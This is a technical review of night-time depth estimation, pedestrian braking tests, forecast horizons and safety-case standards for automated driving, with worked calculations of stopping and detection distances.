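Guo and colleagues' figures hardly support their claim that performance "degrades noticeably at night". At night, VA-DepthNet's δ1 falls by one point and its AbsRel improves slightly, while IEBins scores the same as by day. UniDepth v2's scale errors are too large to reveal any effect of the light. Unfamiliar cameras and roads reduce accuracy far more than darkness does. When VA-DepthNet was trained on KITTI instead of ROVR, its δ1 on ROVR was 15% at best.

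The choice of roads is part of the explanation. Of the 1,190 night images, 1,040 (87%) show highways, the easiest road type, compared with 67% of the normal images. VA-DepthNet has an AbsRel of 0.15 and a δ1 of 91% on highways, compared with 0.28 and 81% in towns. If darkness had no effect, weighting its scores for each road type by the night mix would give an AbsRel of 0.17 and a δ1 of 90%. The same calculation for the normal images gives 0.18 or 0.19 and 88%. So the easier roads account for the improvement in AbsRel and offset a loss of about two points in δ1. The estimate is rough because the published scores are rounded and the scores for each road type already include night images.

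The test also mainly covers the part of the road that headlamps light well. It excludes everything beyond 80 m, and half of the lidar measurements in the training images lie within about 18 m.

Sparse lidar labels are a weaker explanation. Only 2 to 3% of pixels have a measurement, but lidar works as well at night as by day. Guo and colleagues also found that VA-DepthNet kept most of its accuracy with a quarter to half of the labels. Which pixels have measurements matters more than how many do. The processing software discards every pixel in a detected lens flare, so the test leaves out the places where glare does most harm. The lidar also returns fewer measurements from dark surfaces, such as dark clothing.

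Averages can hide rare but severe failures. Guo and colleagues describe one they call "photometric collapse", in which a network may respond to low contrast by producing a nearly flat depth map that loses the structure of the scene. They show examples but don't report how often it happens. If each collapse cut δ1 from 90% to 40%, one in every 25 night images would be enough to produce the two-point loss. For a braking car, that would be far more serious than a slight blurring of every image.

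### Three attempts to improve depth at night

*DepthDark* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes Depth Anything V2 on simulated night images. The simulation starts from about 74,000 computer-generated daytime images, whose depth is known exactly, and darkens them by a random amount. It then adds glare from a library of 7,000 light-source images and four kinds of sensor noise, including photon noise and the stripes that some sensors produce. It does not include motion blur. The model also receives a greyscale copy of each image as a guide to its brightness.

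DASP, a method by Huang and colleagues, keeps self-supervised training but adds a source of information that doesn't depend on brightness. A network trained by day produces short sequences of depth maps. A second network learns to distinguish these from the night network's output, while the night network learns to produce maps that the second network can't tell from daytime ones. Training also penalizes differences between where two successive images place the same point in three-dimensional space. The night network thus learns what streets usually look like in depth, which could be a weakness when something unusual is standing in the road.

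OpenDepth starts from an image-editing model, which has already learned to change an image's style while preserving its structure. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 79,000 images, each paired with a darkened, noisy copy that sometimes also had fog, snow or blur. The model had to estimate the same depth for both versions, produce similar signals for them in its early layers, and reconstruct the clean image from the degraded one.

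All three groups tested their methods on night images from nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and RobotCar (Oxford). The table compares each method with the model it builds on or with the best earlier method in the same test.

| Method | Test | Maximum depth | Compared with | AbsRel | δ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DepthDark | nuScenes | 60 m | Depth Anything V2 | 0.272 → 0.210 | 52% → 63% |
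| DepthDark | RobotCar | 40 m | Depth Anything V2 | 0.235 → 0.157 | 70% → 76% |
| DASP | nuScenes | 60 m | STEPS | 0.292 → 0.276 | 57% → 58% |
| DASP | RobotCar | 60 m | SRNSD | 0.169 → 0.164 | 77% → 78% |
| OpenDepth | nuScenes | not stated | DepthAnything-AC | 0.198 → 0.145 | 73% → 81% |
| OpenDepth | RobotCar | 80 m | DepthAnything-AC | 0.227 → 0.170 | 56% → 73% |

DepthDark and OpenDepth reduce AbsRel by roughly a quarter to a third, while DASP reduces it by 3 to 5%. The table can't be used to rank the three methods, because the groups used different test images and rules. For example, Depth Anything V2 scores 0.272 on nuScenes in the DepthDark tests but 0.200 in the OpenDepth tests.

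OpenDepth's results also benefit from a correction that a moving car doesn't get. Before scoring, Zhang and colleagues adjust each estimated depth map to fit the lidar measurements as closely as possible, which removes any overall error of scale. OpenDepth is also slow, taking 0.7 s per image on a powerful desktop graphics card. A car at 100 km/h travels 20 m in that time. DASP processes 37 images a second on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots.

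Even with these gains, depth estimates for about 20% to 40% of night-time pixels are off by more than a factor of 1.25, compared with 4% for OpenDepth on ordinary KITTI images.

### Detecting other vehicles by their lights

A vehicle with its lights on is easier to detect at night than by day, and night-time detectors usually look for headlamps and rear lights. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2021) quotes a UN lighting regulation that requires automatic high-beam systems to detect an oncoming vehicle at 400 m or more on a straight, level road. The requirement is only 100 m for vehicles ahead travelling in the same direction, and neither figure applies to a broken-down lorry without lights.

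Human drivers also use light from vehicles they can't yet see, such as a glow in the trees or a reflection on a guardrail before a bend. In a 2020 experiment by Oldenziel and colleagues, drivers noticed oncoming vehicles 1.7 s earlier on average than a camera system then in production. A car at 100 km/h covers 47 m in that time.

A detector can learn to use the same clues, but reflections are difficult to label because they have no clear edges. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021) reports that the 2020 researchers drew boxes around reflections in about 700 images and came to doubt that boxes suited them. Ewecker and colleagues at Porsche used a newer dataset that marks each reflection with a single point. Their prototype first finds patches that are brighter than their surroundings, and a small network then classifies each patch by whether it comes from a vehicle.

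On 39 recordings of country roads, the prototype detected the oncoming vehicle about as early as a person and, on average, 1.6 s before the production system. That average excludes the 18 recordings in which the production system missed the vehicle entirely. As a precaution, the prototype reported a vehicle only after detecting it in at least five images, which delayed the report by half a second on average. Newer production cameras may have narrowed the gap since 2020.

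These results help with dimming headlights and anticipating traffic in bends. They don't apply to pedestrians, animals or lost cargo, which give off no light.

### Braking tests in the dark

The American motoring association AAA tested automatic emergency braking in four saloon cars from model years 2024 and 2025. A robotic adult dummy crossed a closed course in daylight and in darkness (ConsumerAffairs, *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*). The cars travelled at 25 mph (40 km/h) (AAA, *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection*). At night, the cars avoided 60% of collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test.

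This is a big improvement, but it still leaves four collisions in ten at a speed from which a car can stop in about 23 m. At that distance, a pedestrian is about 145 pixels tall in the example camera and low beams light the legs, so a shortage of pixels can't explain the failures. However, the dummy enters from the side, which leaves less time to react, and manufacturers design emergency braking, a driver aid, to intervene late because needless braking is also dangerous. A Level 4 car should start braking earlier, so the 60% figure is better evidence about production driver aids than about robotaxis.

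By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy wearing high-visibility clothing. At night, AAA found that the clothing had unpredictable effects, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, had already reported similar problems. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) covers its tests of three cars, identified in Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* as the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. When the dummy wore reflective strips, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down, while the Subaru avoided a collision in almost every trial. A possible reason is that strips shining in the headlights look like a few bright bars rather than a person, although the tests don't show what happened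 inside the software.

In the same study, with a dummy in black clothing and no street lighting, the Mazda reduced its speed by 68% on high beam but only 30% on low beam. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports a similar pattern in earlier tests. The cars with the second-best rating mostly avoided the dummy at up to 40 km/h on high beam, but most struggled on low beam. None of them avoided it at 60 km/h when it was walking along the road. Automotive Fleet reports that only one car, the Nissan Pathfinder, passed every test on both beams.

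Crash statistics are consistent with the track tests. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but Carrier Management (2025) reports that the effect on dark roads is negligible. These statistics describe older cars, so they may not yet reflect the progress AAA measured.

### Darkness and distance together

Night-time depth tests measure up to 40, 60 or 80 m, depending on the test, and the braking tests go up to 60 km/h. A car needs 44 m to stop from 60 km/h and 105 m from 100 km/h. KITScenes and TruckDrive measure depth at such distances, but they report errors by distance rather than by lighting conditions.

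Adding the known effects of darkness and distance together would probably underestimate the combined error, because the low-light results come mostly from nearby surfaces, which headlamps light well. The headlamp light reaching an object falls by a factor of about 11 between 30 and 100 m.

DASP's results contain a hint of how quickly accuracy falls with distance. When Huang and colleagues raised the maximum depth on RobotCar from 40 to 60 m, AbsRel rose from 0.132 to 0.164 and δ1 fell from 85% to 78%. They don't report how many pixels the extra 20 m added. If the added pixels were a fifth of the total, their AbsRel was about 0.29 and their δ1 about 49%. Without matching daytime figures, we can't tell how much of that loss is due to darkness.

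Zhang and colleagues report that at night OpenDepth separates nearby objects clearly but tends to merge distant buildings and stretches of road. They suggest this is partly because the model learns the inverse of distance. On that scale, the gap between 100 and 200 m is only a fifth as large as the gap between 20 and 40 m, so distant objects share a narrow range of values. In a few extremely dark images, the model also places the sky at a finite distance. The scores barely reflect either problem, because the test excludes everything beyond 80 m.

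Researchers could start filling this gap with existing data. ROVR's lidar reaches 200 m even on surfaces that reflect only 10% of the light, and 5% of its measurements in the training images lie beyond 96 m. Scoring the night images separately for each distance range would show how depth error grows with distance at night, at least for surfaces that return a lidar pulse. It would not show how often a car recognises a person in dark clothing 105 m ahead on low beam. Measuring that requires repeated approaches to a dummy at motorway speed, which neither the depth benchmarks nor the AAA and IIHS tests include.

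## How far ahead in time can scene prediction be trusted?

Depth estimates describe only the present, but other road users keep moving while the car brakes, which takes 6 to 8 s from motorway speed. Forecasts of their movements become less accurate with each second ahead, and many tests cover only the first 3 to 5 s.

### Paths, occupied space and generated scenes

Trajectory prediction estimates a future path for each detected road user. A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so most networks output several possible paths with a probability for each. *PAVE* (2025), a driving dataset, defines the two usual error measures. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the prediction horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the horizon. When there are several predicted paths, many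 benchmarks count only the error of the path closest to the actual one.

Occupancy forecasting divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates which will be occupied and by what. Researchers score it by intersection over union (IoU), the number of voxels occupied in both forecast and reality divided by the number occupied in either. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU of each class of object, so pedestrians count as much as buildings.

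Some world models generate future camera images, and others predict compact numerical features that a planner can use directly. Researchers also call many occupancy forecasters world models.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Part of the error comes from road users changing speed. If a forecast assumes constant speed and the road user accelerates or brakes at *a*, the error after *t* seconds is ½*at*². A car ahead that brakes at 5 m/s² is 2.5 m short of its forecast position after one second and 22.5 m short after three. More training can't remove this error if the driver hadn't decided to brake when the forecast was made.

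Training can make such uncertainty worse. *ShoWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that must give a single answer may compromise between two plausible futures. If a car will either turn or go straight on, the network may predict a path between the two, which no driver would take.

Step-by-step prediction adds an error of its own. Many models predict a short interval, feed the result back in as if it were an observation, and repeat. Suppose each step adds a new error ε and enlarges the existing error by a fraction *g*. After *n* steps the total is

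*e* = ε((1 + *g*)^*n* − 1)/*g*.

If each prediction step adds an error of ε = 5 cm and increases the existing error by *g* = 10%, then at five steps a second the total error is 1.6 m after 3 s and 8.2 m after 6 s. If the existing error didn't grow, the totals would be 0.75 m and 1.5 m.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues isolated this effect using Epona, a world model that generates future camera images along with the car's own path. Epona can predict the path all at once or step by step. The step-by-step version's ADE was 1.4 times that of the all-at-once version after one second (0.94 m against 0.66 m) and 1.8 times after three seconds (3.31 m against 1.83 m). Epona produces its outputs by removing noise over repeated rounds. Increasing the rounds from 10 to 100 cut the step-by-step error at three seconds to 2.60 m but did not change the all-at-once error. This would be expected if flaws in each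 output carry over into the next.

One remedy is to shorten the chain of predictions. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Tian and Miao, 2026) does this by first predicting a few intermediate points along a road user's path and then filling in the stretches between them. The paper reports better accuracy on two standard datasets when this method is added to existing models.

### Occupancy forecasts from 1 to 8 s

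*Write, Evolve, Read* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests occupancy forecasts at every second up to 8 s. Its model, PersistWorld, collects the last few seconds of camera data in a single three-dimensional grid. The table shows its results alongside those of SparseWorld-TC, the best earlier camera-based model in the paper's comparison.

| Model | Score | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
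| PersistWorld | IoU | 68% | 67% | 65% | 59% |
| PersistWorld | mIoU | 31% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| SparseWorld-TC | IoU | 50% | 47% | 43% | 34% |
| SparseWorld-TC | mIoU | 28% | 23% | 18% | 12% |

As the prediction horizon grows from 1 to 8 s, PersistWorld loses only a seventh of its IoU but almost half of its mIoU. Buildings and road surface fill most of the occupied voxels and don't move, so IoU mainly reflects how well the model handles the car's own movement.

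Much of the error comes from estimating the present scene rather than predicting how it will change. PersistWorld's mIoU is 83 points short of a perfect score at 8 s, but it is already 69 points short at 1 s. Wang and colleagues tested SparseWorld-TC separately on space that the cameras had already covered and that did not change. Its forecasts reached an IoU of 51% there, only slightly better than the 49% it achieved by carrying its estimate of the present forward unaltered. In space that had changed, forecasting helped more, raising the IoU from 26% to 45%.

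Moving objects matter most to a braking car, and they are the hardest to forecast. Yan and colleagues found that in the first second, the mIoU of several models was 7 to 9 points lower for movable classes, such as cars and pedestrians, than for static ones. In the third second, it was 11 to 18 points lower. The grid accounts for some of this gap. When the researchers moved objects along their true paths and fitted them back into the grid, about 22% of the voxels were wrong within the first second and 35% in the third.

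The sensors' field of view also affects how fast forecasts degrade. *PanoBench* (2026) reports that with a single forward-facing camera, mIoU fell by more than a third between 1 s and 3 s. The camera had recorded much of the relevant space only from far away, or not at all.

These tests are easier than a real emergency. The models in the table received the car's true future path as an input, whereas a real car's path depends on how it responds to the obstacle. PersistWorld's grid also extends only 40 m from the car in each direction, less than the 44 m a car needs to stop from 60 km/h.

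### Which errors the trajectory scores leave out

Trajectory scores usually cover only the road users the system has detected. *MC-DeTra* (2026) evaluates forecasts over 5 s with its detector set to find 80% of vehicles. The other 20% have no forecast and are not counted in the error, although missing a vehicle is worse for a planner than predicting its path badly.

Scoring only the closest of several predicted paths also makes a forecast look more accurate than it is. In two examples from Yan and colleagues, the path rated most likely ended more than 4 m from the vehicle's actual position at 3 s, while a less likely path, with a probability somewhat above 0.15, ended within 2 m. The closest-path error would be under 2 m, but a planner that relied on the most likely path would be wrong by more than 4 m.

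*SAIL* (2026) sorts trajectories by collision risk and generally finds larger prediction errors where the risk is higher. At 1 s, its model and the baseline perform almost equally well. At 6 s, for the riskiest 1% of trajectories, the model's closest predicted path ends 1.5 m from the true position, 9% better than the baseline. Even with the best path chosen afterwards, the error is roughly the distance between a cyclist at the edge of a lane and one in the middle.

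### The KITScenes driving test

KITScenes also includes a test of end-to-end driving models, which plan the car's path directly from sensor data. Schwarzkopf and colleagues ran published models on 483 recorded situations without training them on the dataset. They compared each planned path with the one the human driver took, mainly over 3 s. A constant-velocity baseline assumes the car keeps its current velocity.

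| Model | ADE at 1 s | ADE at 3 s | ADE at 5 s | Ordinary scenes, 3 s | Night scenes, 3 s | No collision within 3 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 0.91 m | 2.30 m | 4.15 m | 2.42 m | 3.37 m | 89% |
| Epona, all at once | 0.66 m | 1.83 m | 3.48 m | 1.66 m | 2.70 m | 96% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.22 m | 0.87 m | 2.00 m | 0.82 m | 0.96 m | 98% |
| Constant velocity | 0.26 m | 1.39 m | 3.28 m | 1.10 m | 1.06 m | 88% |

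The errors roughly double between 3 and 5 s. Part of that increase is artificial, because the models predict only 3 or 4 s ahead and the rest of each path is a constant-velocity extension.

At night, the error is 39% larger for UniAD, 63% larger for Epona and 17% larger for DiffusionDrive, which uses lidar as well as cameras. The constant-velocity baseline uses no images, and its error is slightly smaller at night, so the night drives were probably no harder to extrapolate. This suggests that darkness causes the larger errors, but the evidence is weak because there are only 63 night scenes. Also, if traffic moved faster at night, the same percentage error in estimated speed would produce a larger error in metres.

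The constant-velocity baseline has a lower average displacement error (ADE) than every model that does not receive the car's speed directly as a planning input. DiffusionDrive receives it, and Schwarzkopf and colleagues attribute much of its lead to that input rather than to a better understanding of the scene. Over a few seconds, a car's current motion largely determines where it will be. A gentle, unforeseen acceleration of about 0.8 m/s² would produce the baseline's final error of 3.5 m at 3 s.

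The test is therefore a weak measure of how well a model perceives other road users. A system with no cameras can score better than Epona on ADE, yet it would hit something in 12% of the scenes, compared with 4% for Epona. The collision check uses a lidar snapshot from the start of each scene, so it doesn't test whether a model anticipated anyone's movement. The scenes also lack labels for moving objects, so researchers can't score forecasts of their paths.

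The test is also open-loop, meaning that the model's output never moves the car. A model's path counts as an error if it brakes for a pedestrian earlier than the human driver did, and the model never has to recover if it drifts towards the kerb. To reduce the first problem, the researchers also scored each path against the best of at least three acceptable manoeuvres. DiffusionDrive still came first, but Epona fell behind UniAD, probably because Epona receives no instruction about where to turn.

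### World models inside the planner

A more direct test of a world model is whether it improves a planner's decisions. *See Tomorrow, Act Today* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ForeSight, a planner that uses Epona's predictions of the next 4 s alongside current sensor data. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives in which other road users do not react to the car, the full system scored 89.3 out of 100, while a simple version without the world model scored 86.8.

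Zhang and colleagues also show two failures. In a right turn, the world model predicted the scene correctly, but the planner chose an overly slow path. On a winding road at high speed, the first generated images were accurate, but the later ones were wrong as the road curved more and more sharply. The second failure did not involve anyone's intentions, so better knowledge of human behaviour would not have prevented it. The planned path was still accurate, which they attribute to the current sensor data. This is reassuring about the planner, but it also means that an accurate plan does not show that the forecast was accurate.

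The model in *DeepSight* (2026) predicts features of the scene, viewed from above, at five moments over the next 2 s. The paper describes this as "long-horizon world modeling", and many comparable models predict only about half a second ahead.

The longer horizon helped in simulation. On ten routes, predicting five moments instead of one raised the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for violations, from 75 to 87. The same change lowered the score of an alternative model that encoded image texture from 28 to 15, so a longer horizon helps only if the model can represent the later moments well. The complete system succeeded on 71% of the full set of 220 routes and in 78% of the emergency-braking scenarios. These results support predicting 2 s ahead rather than half a second, but they don't show how accurate a forecast would be at 6 s.

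### Test horizons and braking times

The next table shows how fast the car from the earlier dry-road example would still be travelling at the end of each forecast if the obstacle became perceivable when the forecast began.

| Horizon | Where it is used | Speed left, from 100 km/h | Speed left, from 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | *DeepSight* | 82 km/h | 112 km/h |
| 3 s | main KITScenes driving test | 64 km/h | 94 km/h |
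| 4 s | NAVSIM | 46 km/h | 76 km/h |
| 5 s | *PAVE*, *MC-DeTra* | 28 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 6 s | nuScenes, paths of others | 10 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 8 s | Waymo, paths of others | 0 km/h | 4 km/h |

Most tests of the car's own planning end while a braking car would still be moving fast, although *SpaRC-AD* (2025) extends one to 6 s. Benchmarks for predicting other road users' motion cover longer periods. According to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), these are usually 6 s on nuScenes and 8 s on Waymo's dataset, where scores are averages of results at 3, 5 and 8 s. A good result at 3 s can therefore hide a poor one at 8 s.

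Engineers can reasonably reply to this comparison that a car updates its forecast many times a second rather than following one forecast for eight seconds. A poor estimate of the distant future therefore does little harm if a better one replaces it in time. A forecast for five seconds ahead might put a cyclist 3 m too far left, but updated forecasts may be only a few centimetres out by the time the cyclist is close.

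A corrected forecast helps only while the car can still act on it. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, a tractor is waiting at a farm track ahead, and the network predicts that the tractor will stay there. If the tractor pulls out when the car is 130 m away, the next forecast corrects the mistake and the car stops in 105 m. If the tractor pulls out when the car is 70 m away, the next forecast also corrects the mistake, but the car hits the tractor at about 67 km/h unless it can steer clear.

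The decisive forecast is therefore the last one made while the car could still stop. It has to remain correct at least until the car reaches the tractor, which at constant speed takes the stopping distance divided by the speed:

*d*/*v* = τ + *v*/(2*a*).

On a dry road this is 3.8 s at 100 km/h and 4.6 s at 130 km/h. On a wet road it is 5.0 s and 6.2 s respectively. A 3 s test is too short in all four cases. If the car brakes, its plan has to stay free of collisions for even longer, until the car has stopped.

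Frequent updates also require fast models. ForeSight takes 0.9 s per prediction on a data-centre graphics card, and a car at 100 km/h covers 25 m in that time. PersistWorld makes 23 predictions a second on similar hardware. But speed doesn't help if the network fails to detect the tractor in successive images.

### From a forecast to a safety argument

Better forecasts alone would not show that the car is safe. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a University of York essay, Zou (2026) argues that estimating what is likely to happen is different from assurance, which requires justified confidence that the system stays acceptably safe, including when its sensors degrade or an assumption fails. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops and whether the car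 is still within its limits.

Zou offers no experiment, but the KITScenes night results illustrate the point. Errors were larger at night, but the results don't establish whether darkness caused them, so we can't use them to predict the effect of brighter headlamps. Zou still sees a use for world models and treats prediction and assurance as complementary. Engineers have three main ways to turn a forecast into a claim with stated conditions, and a simple case shows how they differ. A car is travelling at 60 km/h, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 44 m ahead, 1 m from the car's path. The car would reach the pedestrian in 2.7 s and must brake now to stop in time.

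Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region around the forecast. An engineer takes *n* recorded cases not used in training and measures how far each pedestrian ended up from the forecast position. To cover a share 1 − α of new cases, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 cases and α = 5%, that is the 950th smallest error. If it is 0.8 m, the pedestrian should be within 0.8 m of the forecast position in at least 95% of new cases.

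This method works with any network, even a poor one, because worse forecasts produce larger regions. But it assumes that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases, so regions calibrated by day have no guarantee at night. Changing how the car drives can also break the assumption, because pedestrians react to the car.

The 95% is also an average over all cases. If nine pedestrians in ten wait and the region covers 99% of them, it can miss 41% of those who step out and still reach 95% overall. Guaranteeing a very small miss rate α also takes a lot of data, because the method gives a finite region only if the number of calibration cases *n* is at least 1/α − 1. A one-in-a-billion miss rate, as in Czarnecki's sample requirement, would take about a billion calibration cases.

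A reachable set contains every position that a road user could physically reach, given limits that the engineer sets on speed and acceleration. It does not rely on probabilities or training data, and the road user is guaranteed to stay inside it as long as the limits hold. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 8 m after 2.7 s, and could step into the car's path after a third of a second. A car that avoided every reachable position would therefore have to slow to a crawl for everyone standing at a kerb. On a country road, an oncoming car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² could cross 3.5 m into the opposite lane in 1.2 s, so strict worst-case reasoning would rule out two-way traffic.

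Agreed assumptions make the worst case less extreme by excluding behaviour that a careful driver wouldn't plan for either. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into formulas. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at *v*, may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car travels at *v*_f and brakes no harder than *b*_f. With both cars at 100 km/h, ρ = 1 s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *b*_f = 8 m/s², the gap is 63 m. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car would have needed 111 m.

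A safety model therefore depends on which assumptions about other road users are reasonable. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a model should consider, such as road users' maximum speed, braking and response time. It does not set the values, so two manufacturers can both follow it and keep different distances. For the pedestrian at the kerb, they might assume that an adult who is standing still will not suddenly run into the road, but treat a child differently. Someone then has to justify that assumption with data on how pedestrians behave, and the perception system has to tell adults from children at 44 m.

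Engineers can combine the approaches, for example by using agreed assumptions to shrink a reachable set. A cautious planner can also be designed to allow for someone who may be standing behind a parked van that blocks the view. But none of the approaches compensates when the network fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view.

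## How do these failures enter a safety case?

A network can miss a pedestrian in plain view while every part of the car works as designed. The camera delivers a normal image, the software runs without error, and the network produces the output its training led to. Vehicle safety engineering traditionally concentrated on faults, such as a dead sensor or a programming mistake, so engineers need other methods to trace how a missed pedestrian could lead to a collision and to argue that the risk is acceptably small.

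### How engineers build the argument

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane". Context defines the claim's terms, including the ODD and the acceptable level of risk. A strategy splits the claim into smaller ones that together imply it, for example one for each type of hazard. The splitting continues until each claim is narrow enough for evidence, such as a test report, to support it directly. Many engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, strategies, context and evidence.

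*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a reusable tree of this kind. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The first strategy splits this into one claim about operation inside the intended conditions and another about operation outside them. Even a car restricted to lit streets needs the second claim, because a power cut can switch off the street lamps. Lower down, the argument follows the design from the whole vehicle to its subsystems and components. At each level, every safety requirement needs direct evidence, a further breakdown at the next level, or both.

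SACE, from the University of York, does not cover individual components. For machine-learned components, Hawkins and colleagues refer to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), companion guidance on a network's data, training and testing.

### What the standards cover

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken. In its model of cause and effect, a triggering condition activates a dormant weakness in a component, the component's output is wrong, and the car may then behave dangerously. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a patch that confuses the network. The network misses the sign and the car doesn't stop.

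The weakness may also lie in the requirement. If engineers calculate the detection range for 80 km/h on a dry road, the braking figures assumed earlier give 72 m. A network that meets this requirement perfectly will still let the car hit someone on a wet road, where it needs 93 m to stop.

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers set acceptance criteria for the risk, look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, test the dangerous scenarios they know about, and search for others. They must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. They must also keep monitoring the cars in service, because conditions on the road change. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so a network would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

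A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers the learned components themselves. It applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles. It describes properties of machine-learning systems that ISO intends as building blocks for a safety claim, but it doesn't go into the details of deep neural networks. An August 2024 draft has clauses on metrics and thresholds, safety requirements, architecture and data. In February 2026, ISO marked the document as due for revision.

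UL 4600 is a standard for the whole safety case, and it prescribes the topics that the case must address, including the reliability of machine learning and sensing. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the most recent one listed. It is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not fit Level 2 systems. This edition also added automated trucks to the standard's scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

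Manufacturers usually need several of these documents together. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for faults, are not enough for Levels 3 to 5. None of the documents specifies how far away a car must recognise a pedestrian at night, so the manufacturer has to derive that distance.

### A pedestrian on an unlit road at 80 km/h

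Suppose a manufacturer wants a Level 4 car to drive at up to 80 km/h on unlit country roads, dry or wet. One hazard is a person standing in the lane, perhaps next to a broken-down car. The vehicle requirement is that the car stops at least 5 m short of that person.

No car will manage this every time, so the requirement needs an acceptance criterion. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one such collision in 100 million km of night driving, and a car meets a stationary pedestrian in its lane once every 100,000 km. Then at most one encounter in 1,000 may end in a collision. If the manufacturer allocates half of those collisions to failures in the brakes, the planner and everything else, perception may fail in at most one encounter in 2,000.

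The detection range *R* follows from the stopping distance plus two allowances:

*R* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) + *s* + *vt*.

Here *s* is the 5 m gap at standstill, and *t* is how long perception can lose the pedestrian without causing a collision. With a speed of 22.2 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s, a wet-road deceleration of 3.5 m/s² and a *t* of 0.5 s, the terms are 22, 71, 5 and 11 m. The total is 109 m, which the engineers round up to 110 m.

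The half second covers a late first detection as well as later gaps. If the planner releases the brake for half a second at the start of the stop, the car covers 11 m without slowing. Later gaps add less distance because the car is slower, unless the planner treats the road as empty and accelerates. At 72 km/h, accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second lengthens the stop by 16 m, compared with 10 m for coasting. The safety case must therefore also require that the planner not accelerate immediately after losing an obstacle.

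Errors in distance and closing speed can also delay braking. The planner can compensate if the maximum errors are known. Suppose it divides every estimated distance by 1.1 and every estimated closing speed by 0.95. It then brakes in time as long as perception overestimates distance by no more than 10% and underestimates closing speed by no more than 5%. However, with perfect estimates, the car would start to brake earlier than necessary, at 130 m instead of 109 m.

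In each encounter, perception must therefore meet four requirements:

- It detects the pedestrian by the time the car is 110 m away.
- From then until standstill, it loses the pedestrian for at most half a second in total, including any delay in the first detection.
- It overestimates the distance by at most 10%.
- It underestimates the closing speed by at most 5%.

The distance requirement is already hard to meet. In the TruckDrive tests, the best single-camera model had an average error of about 11% at 100 m, even after training on distant objects. In theory, the truck stereo camera from the earlier example does better, with an error of 5 m at 110 m if the matching is off by a quarter of a pixel. But a misalignment of 0.015° in the wrong direction would make the pedestrian appear at about 122 m, slightly over the limit.

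Closing speed is harder still. A car that treated every object as stationary would brake for all the traffic it followed, so it has to measure how the distance changes. If each distance estimate has an independent random error of σ, the typical error of a straight line fitted through *N* estimates over *T* seconds is about

√12 · σ/(*T*√*N*).

With σ = 5 m and 30 images a second, it takes two seconds to reduce the standard error of the speed estimate to 1.1 m/s, which is 5% of the car's speed. Even then, about one estimate in six would be too low by more than 1.1 m/s. The car travels 44 m in those two seconds, so it would have to detect the pedestrian at about 154 m, not 110 m. A sensor that measures speed directly would avoid this delay.

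### Which sequences of errors are dangerous?

A camera that takes 30 images a second records about 220 during this stop. Missing the pedestrian in one image does no harm, but missing them in a hundred in a row almost certainly causes a collision. To find where misses become dangerous, engineers can start from the dangerous behaviour and work backwards through the software, asking which inputs to each component would produce the bad output. Computer scientists call the complete set of such inputs the weakest precondition.

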